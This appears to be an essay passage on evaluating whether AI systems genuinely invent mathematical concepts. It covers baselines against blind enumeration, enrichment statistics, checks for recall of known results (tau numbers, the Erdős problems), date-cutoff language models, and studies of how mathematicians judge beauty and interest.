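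Some of AM's concepts were close to its starting point. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1986) counts one syntactic step from there to multiplication and five to the operation that lists a number's divisors. With ten possible moves at each step, there are only 111,110 definitions within five steps, and Haase agrees that an exhaustive search would eventually have found both operations. But a concept can be close to the start even if few of the definitions around it are interesting. Someone would still have to notice the divisor operation among the other 111,109 definitions.

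Density also depends on the material, as Lenat learned when he moved from mathematical concepts to heuristics. Even within mathematics, some concepts are far out of reach of blind search. *Purposive Discovery of Operators* (Sims and Bresina, 1992) describes a program that searched for the definition of multiplication for Conway numbers, a system that includes the real numbers along with infinite and infinitesimal ones. Each Conway number consists of a left set and a right set of other Conway numbers, so the definition needs formulas for filling both sets. The program considered 1,734 formulas, and each set could use any selection of them, which gives 2³⁴⁶⁸ possible definitions, or about 10¹⁰⁴⁴.

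The program succeeded because it could test formulas against a known requirement. Multiplying two Conway numbers that represent integers had to give the same answer as ordinary multiplication. Testing one formula at a time reduced the job to 3,468 checks, one for each formula on each side. John Conway had needed several weeks of hard thought. The size of a blind search depends on how someone divides up the problem, which Sims and Bresina did here. They also supplied rules of thumb that limited which formulas the program generated.

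### AM with its tasks chosen at random

Lenat tested how much AM's priorities mattered by making the program alternate between the best task on its agenda and a random one. He reports that this slowed AM by only a factor of two, although observers no longer found it credible as a rational researcher.

This result doesn't support the density hypothesis, because AM would have slowed by the same factor of two even if the random tasks had achieved nothing. Half of its tasks would still have been the best available, so it would have needed twice as many tasks to make the same discoveries.

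In one of two harsher versions that Lenat also ran, AM always chose at random among the top 20 tasks on its agenda, and each major discovery took about three times as much processor time. The average task took half as long as usual, because AM gave less time to low-priority tasks, so AM carried out about six times as many tasks per discovery. It would have needed about 20 times as many if only the top task had been useful, so the top of the agenda must have held several useful tasks at once.

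In the harshest version of Lenat's experiment, AM kept every task that any heuristic proposed, chose among them at random, and started with equal ratings for all its concepts. The agenda typically held about 500 tasks, most of the new concepts were poor, and AM became at least a hundred times slower. This is evidence that its priorities mattered a great deal. But Lenat had changed three things at once, and the run was not blind enumeration, because the heuristics still proposed every task. A proper baseline would apply AM's operations to its concepts without using the heuristics.

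### Measuring enrichment

Enrichment is the share of interesting concepts among those a system selects, divided by the share among those blind enumeration produces. If s of n selected concepts are interesting, and b of m blindly generated ones are, then

Enrichment = (s / n) / (b / m)

Suppose blind enumeration produces 10,000 definitions, which is too many to rate. Experts read a random 500 and find five interesting ones. The base rate is 1%, so the full set probably contains about 100 interesting definitions. The experts then read the 50 definitions the system ranks highest and find ten interesting ones, or 20%. The enrichment is 20% / 1% = 20.

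The counts behind this figure are small. An approximate 95% confidence interval comes from dividing and multiplying the estimate by

exp(1.96 × √(1/s − 1/n + 1/b − 1/m))

Here that factor is 2.8, so the interval runs from 7 to 56. The selection rule almost certainly helps, but the data fit a true enrichment of 10 about as well as one of 40. Rating more of the blind output narrows the interval, up to a point:

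| Blind definitions rated | Interesting | Interval for an enrichment of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 7 to 56 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 10 to 40 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 11 to 37 |

After the first 2,000, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 50 selected definitions, so the experts should spend their time on more of those.

Three impressive definitions would prove nothing about this system's selection rule, because someone who read a random 300 of the roughly 10,000 blindly enumerated definitions would find three good ones on average.

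Lenat himself graded 13.5% of AM's new concepts as winners. AM's enrichment would be 13.5 if 1% of a blind run's concepts were winners, but only 1.35 if Dietterich was right and the share was higher, say 10%. Nobody can tell which figure is closer without a graded blind run.

By DeLaVina's figures, Graffiti's beagle filter kept ten of 23 conjectures, including four of the six interesting ones, an enrichment of about 1.5 over the filters before it. But keeping ten at random would preserve at least four of the interesting ones about one time in five, so this could easily have been luck.

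Enrichment cannot exceed 1 divided by the base rate. In the worked example the limit is 100, but if a quarter of the blind output were interesting, even a perfect selection rule could reach only 4. An evaluator should therefore also report the base rate. A system with an enrichment of 2 in a space where interesting concepts are very common may select well, but much of the credit for its concepts belongs to whoever chose the space. Enrichment also doesn't measure how many interesting concepts the system misses. In the example, the system's top 50 include only ten of the roughly 100 good definitions.

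### Designing the comparison

The blind version should have the same starting concepts and production rules as the system, with every form of selection switched off, including selection inside the generator, such as HR's limit on complexity. Enumerating the simplest definitions first already favours simple concepts, and in FERMAT a similar preference did much better than random choice. The blind version is therefore worth running twice, once in random order and once with the simplest definitions first. If the system beats only the random order, it may have learned little more than a preference for simple definitions.

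Both versions should also get the same computing time. Scoring takes time, so the blind version will usually produce more definitions. Suppose that in an hour the system generates 1,000 definitions and selects 50, ten of them interesting, while blind enumeration generates 10,000, of which 100 are interesting. Blind enumeration has found more, but a mathematician would have to read about 1,000 of its definitions to find ten interesting ones. The selection rule saves reading time, which is usually scarcer than computing time. If a program could quickly check whether each definition was useful, as in the Conway example, the blind version might be the better choice.

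The evaluator has to count every run, including those whose lists are not submitted. The system's makers should fix the number of runs and the rule for choosing the final list before anyone rates the output. If they run the system 20 times and submit the best list, they have done part of the selection themselves.

Raters should not know where a definition came from. All the definitions should use the same notation and neutral names, since a rater who sees "primes" will react differently from one who sees "numbers with two divisors". The evaluator should also remove duplicates by the same method for each source, shuffle the definitions, and have several people rate each one. Afterwards, the evaluator can ask the raters to guess each definition's source. If they guess much better than chance, the presentation may have revealed the sources, and the ratings are less trustworthy.

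A third group should consist of definitions that mathematicians introduced in recent papers, restated in the same notation. Without this group, a result of 20% for the system is hard to interpret. The system is doing nearly as well as published mathematicians if the raters find 25% of the human definitions interesting, but it is far behind if they find 90% interesting. If they rate the human definitions no higher than the blind ones, they probably cannot judge definitions out of context, so their ratings of the system's definitions mean little too. Authors and referees have already selected the human definitions, so these should be compared with the system's final list, not with everything it generated. The human definitions should also come from papers on subjects the system can work in, because a definition that needs three pages of background would stand out immediately.

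### When the generator is a language model

A language model has no production rules to run blindly. Every definition it writes reflects what it learned from the definitions people write, so switching off the scoring and ranking around the model doesn't remove its learned preferences. Random strings of symbols would also be a poor baseline, because almost none of them would be definitions and any system would look good by comparison.

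The practical alternative to blind enumeration is to compare the system with independent samples from the same model, using the same prompt and budget. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) made this comparison on nine problems about mathematical bounds. It tested ShinkaEvolve, in which language models repeatedly revise earlier programs, against two simpler methods, with $20 for each method on each problem. One method sampled programs independently and kept the best, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other generated programs in batches, showing the model a random choice of earlier programs that had run without errors, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so the exact scores mean little, but it showed no clear advantage over the simpler methods.

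Human choices about the prompt and the problem's formulation made more difference. In a problem about packing circles into a square, ShinkaEvolve reached its best known result in all three runs when the prompt contained expert hints, but in only one of three without them. In another problem, where lower was better, every method improved the previous bound only from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers reformulated the problem, every method reached 0.3482. An evaluator who gives the system a better prompt or formulation than the baseline will therefore measure the work of whoever wrote it.

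A later result is more favourable to elaborate search. In *Distribution Matching Evolutionary Algorithms for Rare Event Sampling* (2026), an evolutionary method found the best bound, or tied for it, on every problem when it and the same two simple methods each generated 5,000 programs. But methods that generate the same number of programs can use different amounts of computation, because a prompt that contains earlier programs is longer. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) argues for matching the number of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. It also describes a check, rerunning candidate programs, that eliminated a fivefold headline improvement on one task. These experiments all concern results that a program can score automatically, and selecting definitions may be harder.

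With this baseline, enrichment measures only what the surrounding system adds to the model. If the model already writes good definitions on its own, the enrichment may be close to 1, even though the output is excellent. To estimate the model's own contribution, an evaluator can add a version that combines definitions mechanically in the same formal language, as HR does. But a model that beat this version might have better judgment or might remember more mathematics, and the ratings would not show which.

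### Human invention as generation and selection

One objection is that people also invent by generating candidates and keeping a few. In the early 20th century, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré proposed that the unconscious mind forms many combinations of ideas and that a sense of beauty lets only the promising ones reach consciousness. In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell generalised the idea, describing creative thought as blind variation and selective retention. By "blind" he meant that the thinker doesn't know beforehand which variations will succeed, not that all variations are equally likely. Lenat similarly saw mathematical research as a search among many legal moves, in which each mathematician uses their own criteria to avoid searching blindly.

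If these accounts are right, it would be unfair to deny that a program invented a concept merely because it also generated thousands of others, since mathematicians discard ideas too, and theirs are just harder to count. The comparison with blind enumeration is still necessary because, on Poincaré's account, invention is mostly a matter of selecting the good ideas. A program's maker may have done that selecting by picking out the good definitions, and enrichment measures how much of it the program did.

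Campbell also held that people rarely search blindly because they have shortcuts, which are themselves products of earlier variation and selection. A concept can be such a shortcut, and its value then lies partly in how it helps later searches. Enrichment doesn't measure that part of its value, because it treats each concept as a separate item on a list.

### Whether earlier concepts make later search cheaper

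Haase argues that brute force could not have replaced AM, because the concepts AM formed on the way to its discoveries let it focus its later search.

Identifying useful concepts early can greatly shorten the search. With ten moves at each step, a million definitions lie six steps from the start. If a program identifies a useful concept at the third step and continues from that one alone, it considers about 1,000 definitions to reach the concept and 1,000 more to complete the remaining steps. If it cannot identify which of the first 1,000 to keep, it has to continue from all of them and saves nothing.

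AM provides an example of each outcome. It built further concepts from the primes, and Haase traces its version of Goldbach's conjecture to a heuristic that restricted addition to prime numbers. But AM used Canonize, the operation that had produced numbers, only once. Canonize could recognise only a few simple changes to lists, such as reordering or replacing elements, so it could do nothing with the numbers it had created.

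An ablation, an experiment that removes one component and measures the effect, can show whether a concept made later search cheaper. The system tackles the same set of new problems several times, with the same budget each time:

| Version | What the system is given | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The concept, under a name | |
| Deleted | Neither the concept nor permission to define it again | Success that does not depend on the concept |
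| Written out | The definition, but no name for it | The benefit of a short name |
| Placebo | A dull definition of the same length | The effect of having any extra definition |

If the concept matters, the full version should solve more problems than the deleted and placebo versions, or solve the same ones with less compute. The system must not have used these problems when forming the concept. The comparison should also count the compute used to find the concept. A concept that took a million tokens to find and saves 20,000 on each problem breaks even after 50 problems.

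Researchers have run experiments like this on lemmas, which are minor theorems that help to prove others. LEGO-Prover is a language-model system that adds lemmas to a library as it works. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) reports that the system's proofs reused only one of the more than 20,000 lemmas it had learned, and only once, although the library had seemed to help. The system solved only one fewer question when it was prevented from sharing lemmas between problems.

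*LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) traced LEGO-Prover's apparent advantage to extra computing. In one test with OpenAI's o3-mini model, LEGO-Prover solved 27.8% of the problems and a simpler method without a library solved 19.4%, each with 50 attempts per problem. But each LEGO-Prover attempt used about 14 times as much computing. With the same computing budget as the simpler method, LEGO-Prover had only four attempts per problem and solved 15.3%.

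*DreamProver*, which shares an author with that critique, gives better evidence that a library can help. The system groups similar lemmas, replaces each group with more general ones, and discards those it seldom uses. On 154 inequality problems, it proved 104 with its learned library and 55 without one. A version that skipped the grouping had a much larger library but proved only 53, so having more lemmas did not help by itself. Across three areas of mathematics, the system reused 58% of its lemmas on new problems, and 71% of its successful proofs used lemmas from the library. It also used about half as many tokens per problem as Hilbert, a rival system. That figure covers only solving the test problems, so a full comparison would have to add the tokens used to build the library.

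Definitions need the same test, but it is harder to run on them. A lemma deleted from a library is gone unless the prover proves it again, but a language model can reintroduce a familiar concept under another name or use it without naming it. It is hard to make such a model forget the colours of a chessboard, so deleting the definition of colour from its library would show little about how much the concept helps.

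## Checking that the concept is new and not recalled

A system could beat blind enumeration, and do its later searches with less computation, by using concepts it remembers from textbooks. The next check is therefore whether the concept was new, and to whom.

### New to the program and new to mathematics

The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes psychological creativity, which produces ideas that are new to whoever has them, from historical creativity, which produces ideas that nobody has had before. Every historically new idea is also psychologically new. A pupil who works out alone that there are infinitely many primes has had a psychologically new idea, but not a historically new one, because Euclid proved the same result more than two thousand years ago.

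Psychological novelty is evidence about the program's ability. If a program reaches the concept of prime numbers from material that does not contain it, its method can form a concept that mathematicians already know is good. A historically novel concept is new to mathematics, but it may be worth very little. For example, the multiples of 57 whose third digit is 4 have probably never been defined before, but they are of little mathematical interest.

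Historical novelty also indirectly proves psychological novelty, because a program cannot recall an idea that nobody has had. With AM or HR, an evaluator can check psychological novelty directly by reading the starting material. With a language model, establishing historical novelty is often the only way to check.

### HR's refactorable numbers

HR's best-known concept is the refactorable numbers. These are the integers whose number of divisors is itself a divisor. The first twelve integers include five of them:

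| Integer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of divisors | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Refactorable | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

The entry *Refactorable numbers* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), the standard reference collection, continues the list with 18, 24, 36, 40 and 56.

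Odd refactorable numbers are always squares. The divisors of a number n form pairs, d with n/d. For 12, the pairs are 1 and 12, 2 and 6, and 3 and 4. A divisor d has no separate partner only when d equals n/d, as 3 does for 9, so only squares have an odd number of divisors. If n is odd and refactorable, its number of divisors divides n, so that number is also odd and n is a square.

HR produced this concept from tables about the integers up to 100, the first time Colton tried the program on number theory. Colton picked the sequence out of the output before he knew its definition. He liked its mix of odd and even numbers and its lack of an obvious pattern, so he looked it up in the Encyclopedia, which then had about 47,000 entries. It wasn't there, and a preliminary search of the literature didn't find it either.

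HR contributed conjectures about refactorable numbers. *Automatic Invention of Integer Sequences* (Colton, Bundy and Walsh, 2000) describes an extension to HR that compares a new sequence with those in the Encyclopedia and proposes relationships. It produced the conjectures that no perfect number (one equal to the sum of its smaller divisors, such as 6) is refactorable, and that refactorable numbers leave a remainder of 0, 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 8. Colton proved both. Another of HR's conjectures was, in effect, that a square refactorable number is never divisible by one less than its number of divisors. The first counterexample is 36,360,900, which has 135 divisors and is divisible by 134.

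By 2000 the Encyclopedia had accepted all 17 of the HR sequences that the team had submitted. The team submitted only sequences about which HR had also made an interesting conjecture. One of them lists the numbers that contain their number of divisors as a digit, such as 14, which has four divisors. Its OEIS entry, *Number of divisors is a digit in the base 10 representation*, credits HR with inventing it.

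In one ten-minute run, HR produced 233 sequences. The Encyclopedia already contained 51 of them, including 14 of the 120 sequences classed there as fundamental. Colton and colleagues dismissed 45 of the other 182 as finite or too specialised and judged the remaining 137 worth investigating. But HR tested novelty by searching a local copy of the Encyclopedia, so "new" meant only that the sequence was missing from that collection.

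### Tau numbers

Colton published an article on the refactorable numbers in February 1999, presenting them as a machine's invention. On 23 March, two readers, Robert Kennedy and Curtis Cooper of Central Missouri State University, wrote to him. They had already defined the concept and called them "tau numbers", after the Greek letter that often stands for the number of divisors.

Kennedy and Cooper (1990), in *Tau Numbers, Natural Density, and Hardy and Wright's Theorem 437*, trace the idea to a colleague, Alvin Tinsley, who was looking for suitable questions about divisors. They proved that tau numbers have density zero, meaning that their share of the integers up to x shrinks towards zero as x grows. The share falls slowly, from 16% of the integers up to 100 to about 4% of those up to ten million.

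Kennedy and Cooper had not been first either. *Divisibility of the κ-fold iterated divisor function of n into n* cites a 1985 paper by Claudia Spiro whose title asks how often the number of divisors of n is a divisor of n. Kennedy and Cooper's short list of references does not include it. According to OEIS, Spiro showed that the number of such integers up to x is roughly

x / (√(log x) · log log x)

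Dividing Spiro's estimate by x gives a share that tends to zero, so the estimate already implied Kennedy and Cooper's theorem. Colton later conjectured that there are always at least half as many refactorable numbers as primes. There are about x / log x primes up to x, so Spiro's estimate implies that the ratio of refactorable numbers to primes grows without limit, roughly like √(log x) / log log x. This proves the conjecture for large enough x, and Spiro's estimate came 14 years before Colton made it. Joshua Zelinsky published a proof for large enough x in 2002.

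Zelinsky also proved another of Colton's conjectures, that three consecutive integers are never all refactorable (MathWorld, *Refactorable Number*). Luca estimated how many pairs of consecutive refactorable numbers there are up to x, such as 8 and 9 or 1,520 and 1,521 (*Consecutive integers divisible by the number of their divisors*, 2016). The count grows almost as fast as √x, which confirms Colton's conjecture that there are infinitely many such pairs.

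In an addendum to his article, Colton accepted that HR had reinvented tau numbers, but thought it fortunate that the Encyclopedia had lacked them, because otherwise his team might not have developed them. HR had not been given any papers, so it cannot have recalled the idea from Spiro or from Kennedy and Cooper. The later publications are evidence that the concept was worth having, even though it was not new to mathematics.

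### Why recall is harder to exclude for language models

A language model's training text is far too long for anyone to read, and its developers rarely publish it. Even if the full text were available, searching it for a concept's name would miss passages that describe the concept in other words. The model may also have learned the parts of an idea from several sources, or found the idea through a web search during the run.

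A simple test is to ask the model directly about the later work. *IdeaScientist* (2026) gave each of five models the titles of ten recent papers and asked what the papers contained, withholding the abstracts because they would have given the contents away. For a concept, the equivalent is to give the model the established name and ask for a definition. An accurate definition shows that the model has already learned the concept, unless the name gives it away. A wrong definition is weaker evidence that it hasn't, because the model may have learned the concept without connecting it to that name.

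A model may have seen material even if it is unpublished. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released the first batch of First Proof, ten problems whose solutions they had not yet published. They had tried the problems on language models to check that no answers were available. But Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that a partial proof for one problem, written by the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, soon turned up in an archived copy of his website. Hairer had overlooked it.

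### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems scattered through papers and letters. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website that marks each as open or solved. In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney thought Problem 339 looked too easy to still be open. He asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who was working at OpenAI, then used GPT-5 to look for more. Their account in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists ten problems whose published solutions they found this way.

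According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Sellke had posted that the ten problems were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". Futurism's *Do the Math* explains that "open" on Bloom's site meant only that he personally knew of no paper with a solution.

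GPT-5 had pointed to existing papers, so the mistake was in the announcement. Recall is harder to detect when a model writes out a proof and cites nothing. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto posted a proof of Problem 333 that he and Liam Price had obtained from an AI model. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the question in a 1977 paper, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that Problem 397, which a model also "solved", had appeared in a 2012 selection test for China's Mathematical Olympiad team. In both cases, the earlier solution doesn't show whether the model remembered it or worked the problem out afresh.

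In January 2026 Barreto and Price obtained a solution to Erdős Problem 728 from GPT-5.2 Pro, and nobody found an earlier one. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a search by KoishiChan, a forum member who had often traced supposedly new AI solutions to existing papers. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that people had found similar results with similar proofs, and that most of the earlier AI solutions were later found in the literature.

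Tao's public list of AI work on these problems allows a rough estimate of how often a seemingly new result has a precedent. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts 57 entries in which an AI system found a result with little human help and nobody has identified comparable literature. In another 24, people found comparable literature only afterwards. So about 30% of the 81 results that might have seemed new at first had a close precedent. The true figure is probably higher, since people have had little time to search for precedents to the latest results.

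A Google DeepMind study ran a model on 700 problems marked open and reported 13 successes. *From Solvers to Research* classes only five of the 13 as apparently new, and Quanta Magazine only four.

Once models began to solve problems that really were open, evaluators could no longer assume that each solution came from a paper they didn't know about. Most mathematicians had believed the unit distance conjecture, so the model that disproved it in May 2026 was probably not repeating a forgotten disproof. But a new proof can still use borrowed ideas, and a search of published papers will not find them if they came from unpublished work. Liu reports that after OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems in August 2026, researchers in the field raised the possibility that key ideas had come from their own unpublished work.

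It is harder to check that a concept is new than to check that a solution to an open problem is new. An open problem has a fixed statement, and people who care about it keep track of attempts. Nobody keeps a list of concepts that mathematicians have yet to define, and the same concept may have several definitions and names.

### How to look for an earlier version

A search for precedents can go as follows:

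1. Write down equivalent definitions. One of HR's functions counts the ways to write n as a × b with b a multiple of a. For 36 there are four: 1 × 36, 2 × 18, 3 × 12 and 6 × 6. But b is a multiple of a exactly when a² divides n, so the function simply counts the squares that divide n (here 1, 4, 9 and 36). Someone who searched only for HR's wording would miss that much more familiar description. Names need the same treatment, since a search for "refactorable" would find neither "tau numbers" nor Spiro's title.
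2. Compare values or examples. Enough of them are needed to separate different concepts. Colton and colleagues point out that among the integers from 1 to 5, the primes and the non-squares are the same numbers: 2, 3 and 5. The integer 6 separates them. Concepts from other fields can often be turned into sequences too, for instance by counting the graphs with a given property on one, two, three and more vertices. Matching values suggest that two definitions agree, and a proof has to confirm it.
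3. Search by meaning. Language models are good at this even when the wording differs. Google's Gemini found a passing remark in a 1981 paper that solved Erdős Problem 1089, although the paper's author had not realised it. There are also search engines that look up Mathlib's contents by meaning. A person should open every reference that a language model supplies, because models sometimes invent them.
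4. Ask specialists, including some from neighbouring fields. Publishing the definition is a good way to reach people the evaluator would not have thought of. It took a few hours to expose the problem with 333 and less than six weeks to bring the letter about tau numbers.

If the search finds a match, the evaluator should check its date and record how closely it matches the concept. A model cannot have learned a concept in training from a paper that appeared after its training data ended, although it may have found the paper online or learned the idea from an earlier draft. An identical definition shows that the concept is not historically new, but a concept that only resembles a construction in another field may still contain a new idea.

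If the search finds nothing, the evaluator can conclude only that no earlier version has been found so far. The write-up of Problem 728 states its conclusion this way and adds that nobody can rule out an undiscovered precedent. The evaluator can at least list the definitions, databases and people consulted, so that others can extend the search.

### Training a model on text from before a certain date

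A stronger test is to train a model only on text from before a concept existed and see whether it forms the concept. Mathematicians already know the concept's worth, and the model's training data cannot have included it. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that Demis Hassabis proposed a physics version as a test for artificial general intelligence. Researchers would train a system on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915.

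Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, suggest Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, which introduced the Turing machine, as a mathematical target. Their model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and learned from English text published before 1931. They do not report trying to get it to invent Turing machines. They did test whether talkie and smaller models like it, given a few examples, could write programs in Python, a language created about sixty years after their cutoff. With 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved only some very simple ones. In the best example, talkie saw a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This shows some grasp of inverse operations, but it did not require a new concept.

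Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model called TypewriterLM on text from 1700 to 1913. They measured how surprising it found short descriptions of historical events:

Surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) / (length of the text in bytes)

If the model gives a 100-byte description a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰, the description's surprise score is 1.2 bits per byte. With models trained on historical text, descriptions of events after the training cutoffs had higher scores, while a modern model's scores stayed fairly flat across the years. This is evidence that the cutoffs mostly worked, but a single leaked document could be enough to ruin a test of a single concept.

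Levine and colleagues describe models of this kind as free of contamination "by construction", but their own results show otherwise. An earlier version of talkie knew about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws, and the released version knows of the United Nations and the division of Germany after the war. The two projects identify several ways for later knowledge to get in:

- Catalogues give some modern documents the wrong date.
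- Old books have new introductions, footnotes or library notes. One model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 produced the phrase "Digitized by Google".
- AI systems that transcribe scanned pages sometimes insert modern facts.
- Modern models help to turn the trained model into one that can hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues used Claude to rate talkie's answers and to write conversations with it. Luo and colleagues instead built TypewriterLM's example answers from old documents, allowing only words from the source passage and a short list of common function words. But Claude still wrote some of the questions, which people then checked.

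Luo and colleagues also check for leaks by asking the model to explain events and give their dates. Correct answers about events after the cutoff suggest a leak. For a mathematical test, the questions should include other mathematical concepts from the years just after the cutoff, because the training data could include a later textbook even if the model can't answer questions about later politics.

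If a model trained on text without the concept fails to invent it, we currently learn little, because these models are weak. TypewriterLM answered 43% of a set of easy school science questions correctly, while a modern model with about half as many parameters answered 77%. The training text may also lack material that the inventor used. For example, Turing's paper addressed a problem from a 1928 German textbook, and talkie's training text is mainly English. A useful control would be to train the same kind of model on text that includes the concept. If that model can't explain or use the concept, we learn nothing from the first model's failure to invent it.

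A success would be much more informative, provided the question did not contain the answer. The question could ask for a precise definition of what a person can calculate by following rules, which would leave the model to come up with most of Turing's idea. But asking it to imagine a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape would give it much of that idea. Those words were all in use by 1930, so checking the question for modern vocabulary would not reveal the hint.

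## What mathematicians' judgments of interest track

If nobody can find an earlier version of a concept, the next check is to ask mathematicians whether it is interesting. To interpret their answers, an evaluator needs to know what influences those answers and how much mathematicians agree. Researchers have studied this mostly for theorems, proofs and contest problems. The one large study in this section that also covers definitions suggests that people value definitions for different reasons.

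### Accounts of mathematical value

In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), the number theorist G. H. Hardy argued that the best mathematics is serious as well as beautiful. A theorem is serious if it connects significant ideas, and Hardy associated significance with generality and depth. One of his examples of a fact that isn't serious is that 8712 and 9801 are the only four-digit numbers, apart from a few trivial cases, that are multiples of their own reversals (8712 = 4 × 2178 and 9801 = 9 × 1089). Hardy thought beauty also required unexpectedness, inevitability and economy. The fact about reversals is unexpected, so a program that measured only surprise would still count it as interesting.

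In a 2007 essay, Terence Tao listed 21 qualities that can make a piece of mathematics good, including beauty, depth, strength, creativity and definitiveness, and said the list was incomplete. He argued that good mathematics of any kind tends to lead to more good mathematics. Experienced mathematicians can sometimes sense this early, when new work looks like "a piece of a larger puzzle".

The topologist William Thurston treated human understanding as the main goal of mathematics, and in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) he asked how mathematicians advance it. He noted that people understand a single concept in many ways. The derivative, for example, is the slope of a graph, a rate of change and the best linear approximation near a point. On this view, a definition is good if it helps people think, even if nobody has yet used it to prove a hard theorem. Gian-Carlo Rota similarly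 held that when mathematicians call a proof beautiful, they mean that it enlightens them.

These accounts can conflict over the same concept. The degree of a vertex would do poorly on depth, one of Hardy's criteria. But it would do well by Thurston's standard, because it makes it easy to understand why no walk crosses each of Königsberg's bridges exactly once, and by Tao's, because it led to a great deal of graph theory.

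### Asking mathematicians about theorems and proofs

In 1990 David Wells reported an early poll in *The Mathematical Intelligencer*, a magazine for mathematicians. Sixty-eight readers had rated the beauty of 24 theorems from 0 to 10. They rated e^(iπ) = −1, the infinitude of the primes, and Euler's formula V + F = E + 2 for the corners, faces and edges of a solid highest. They rated a complicated identity about partitions, the ways of writing a number as a sum, lowest. Wells showed the theorems without proofs, yet some readers marked one down because it had no simple proof, and others marked theorems down for being too easy. He concluded that mathematicians agree about beauty much less than people suppose, though he called his study small and crude.

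Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, asked 255 mathematicians, more than half of them doctoral students, to think of a proof they had recently read or refereed. Each then rated how accurately 80 adjectives described it. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of adjectives that people tend to apply together, found four largely independent dimensions:

- aesthetics (striking, ingenious, deep, beautiful)
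- intricacy (dense, difficult, and the opposite of simple)
- utility (practical, informative, useful)
- precision (careful, meticulous, rigorous)

The correlation between "beautiful" and "simple" was 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero, although many mathematicians have equated beauty with simplicity. "Beautiful" correlated much more strongly with "elegant" (0.75), "enlightening" (0.57) and "deep" (0.53). The correlation with "enlightening" gives some support to Rota. A program that rewards simplicity, as HR did, is therefore probably not rewarding beauty, at least in proofs.

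"Interesting" was not among the 80 adjectives. "Fruitful" may be the closest to what an evaluator wants to know about a concept, and it belonged about equally to aesthetics and utility. A panel that gives only one overall score could be mixing these dimensions in unknown proportions, so it is better to ask panelists about each one separately.

That study could not measure agreement because every participant chose a different proof. Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, therefore showed 112 mathematicians the same proof of the Sylvester–Gallai theorem: if finitely many points in a plane do not all lie on one line, then some line passes through exactly two of them. The proof picks a line through at least two of the points, and one of the points off that line, so that the distance between them is as small as possible. If the line contained three of the points, two of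 them would lie on the same side of the foot of the perpendicular from the chosen point (one may lie exactly at the foot). The one nearer the foot would then be even closer to the line joining the other to the chosen point, which contradicts the choice.

The proof comes from *Proofs from THE BOOK*, an anthology of beautiful proofs whose editors call this proof "simply the best". But on an aesthetics scale from 4 to 20, 60.4% of the mathematicians scored it below the midpoint and 31.5% above. The researchers sorted the participants into three groups. One group of 51 found the proof beautiful, precise and useful, another of 36 rated it low on everything, and the remaining 25 found it useful but neither beautiful nor precise. Neither research field nor career stage explained who belonged to which group.

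In *Are Aesthetic Judgements Purely Aesthetic?*, the same researchers, Inglis and Aberdein, later repeated the experiment with 203 mathematicians. Half of them were shown where the proof came from in a short citation in brackets, which was the only difference between the two groups. Pure mathematicians who saw the citation gave the proof an average aesthetics score of 12.69, against 10.55 from those who didn't. Applied mathematicians gave similar scores either way (10.43 and 10.81), perhaps because fewer of them knew the book's reputation. The citation did not detectably change anyone's ratings of intricacy, precision or utility.

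These figures also show how unreliable a small panel is. The published confidence interval for the effect on pure mathematicians (0.71 to 3.58 points) implies that their individual scores had a standard deviation of about 4 points. A four-person panel's average score would then have a standard error of about 2 points, roughly as large as the effect of naming the book. Halving this error would take 16 raters.

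### Comparing pairs instead of giving scores

Some of this disagreement may come from the scale. Two mathematicians can rank a set of proofs in the same order while one gives all of them higher scores. Rentuya Sa and colleagues avoided this problem by showing people two equations at a time and asking which was more beautiful. They then gave each equation i a score βᵢ that best fitted the choices, using the Bradley–Terry model:

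Probability that i beats j = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

Based on British mathematicians' choices, Euler's identity ranked first among 20 equations, with a score of 2.39, and an identity from geometry ranked last, with −1.46. Under the model, the mathematicians would choose Euler's identity in about 98% of direct comparisons between the two.

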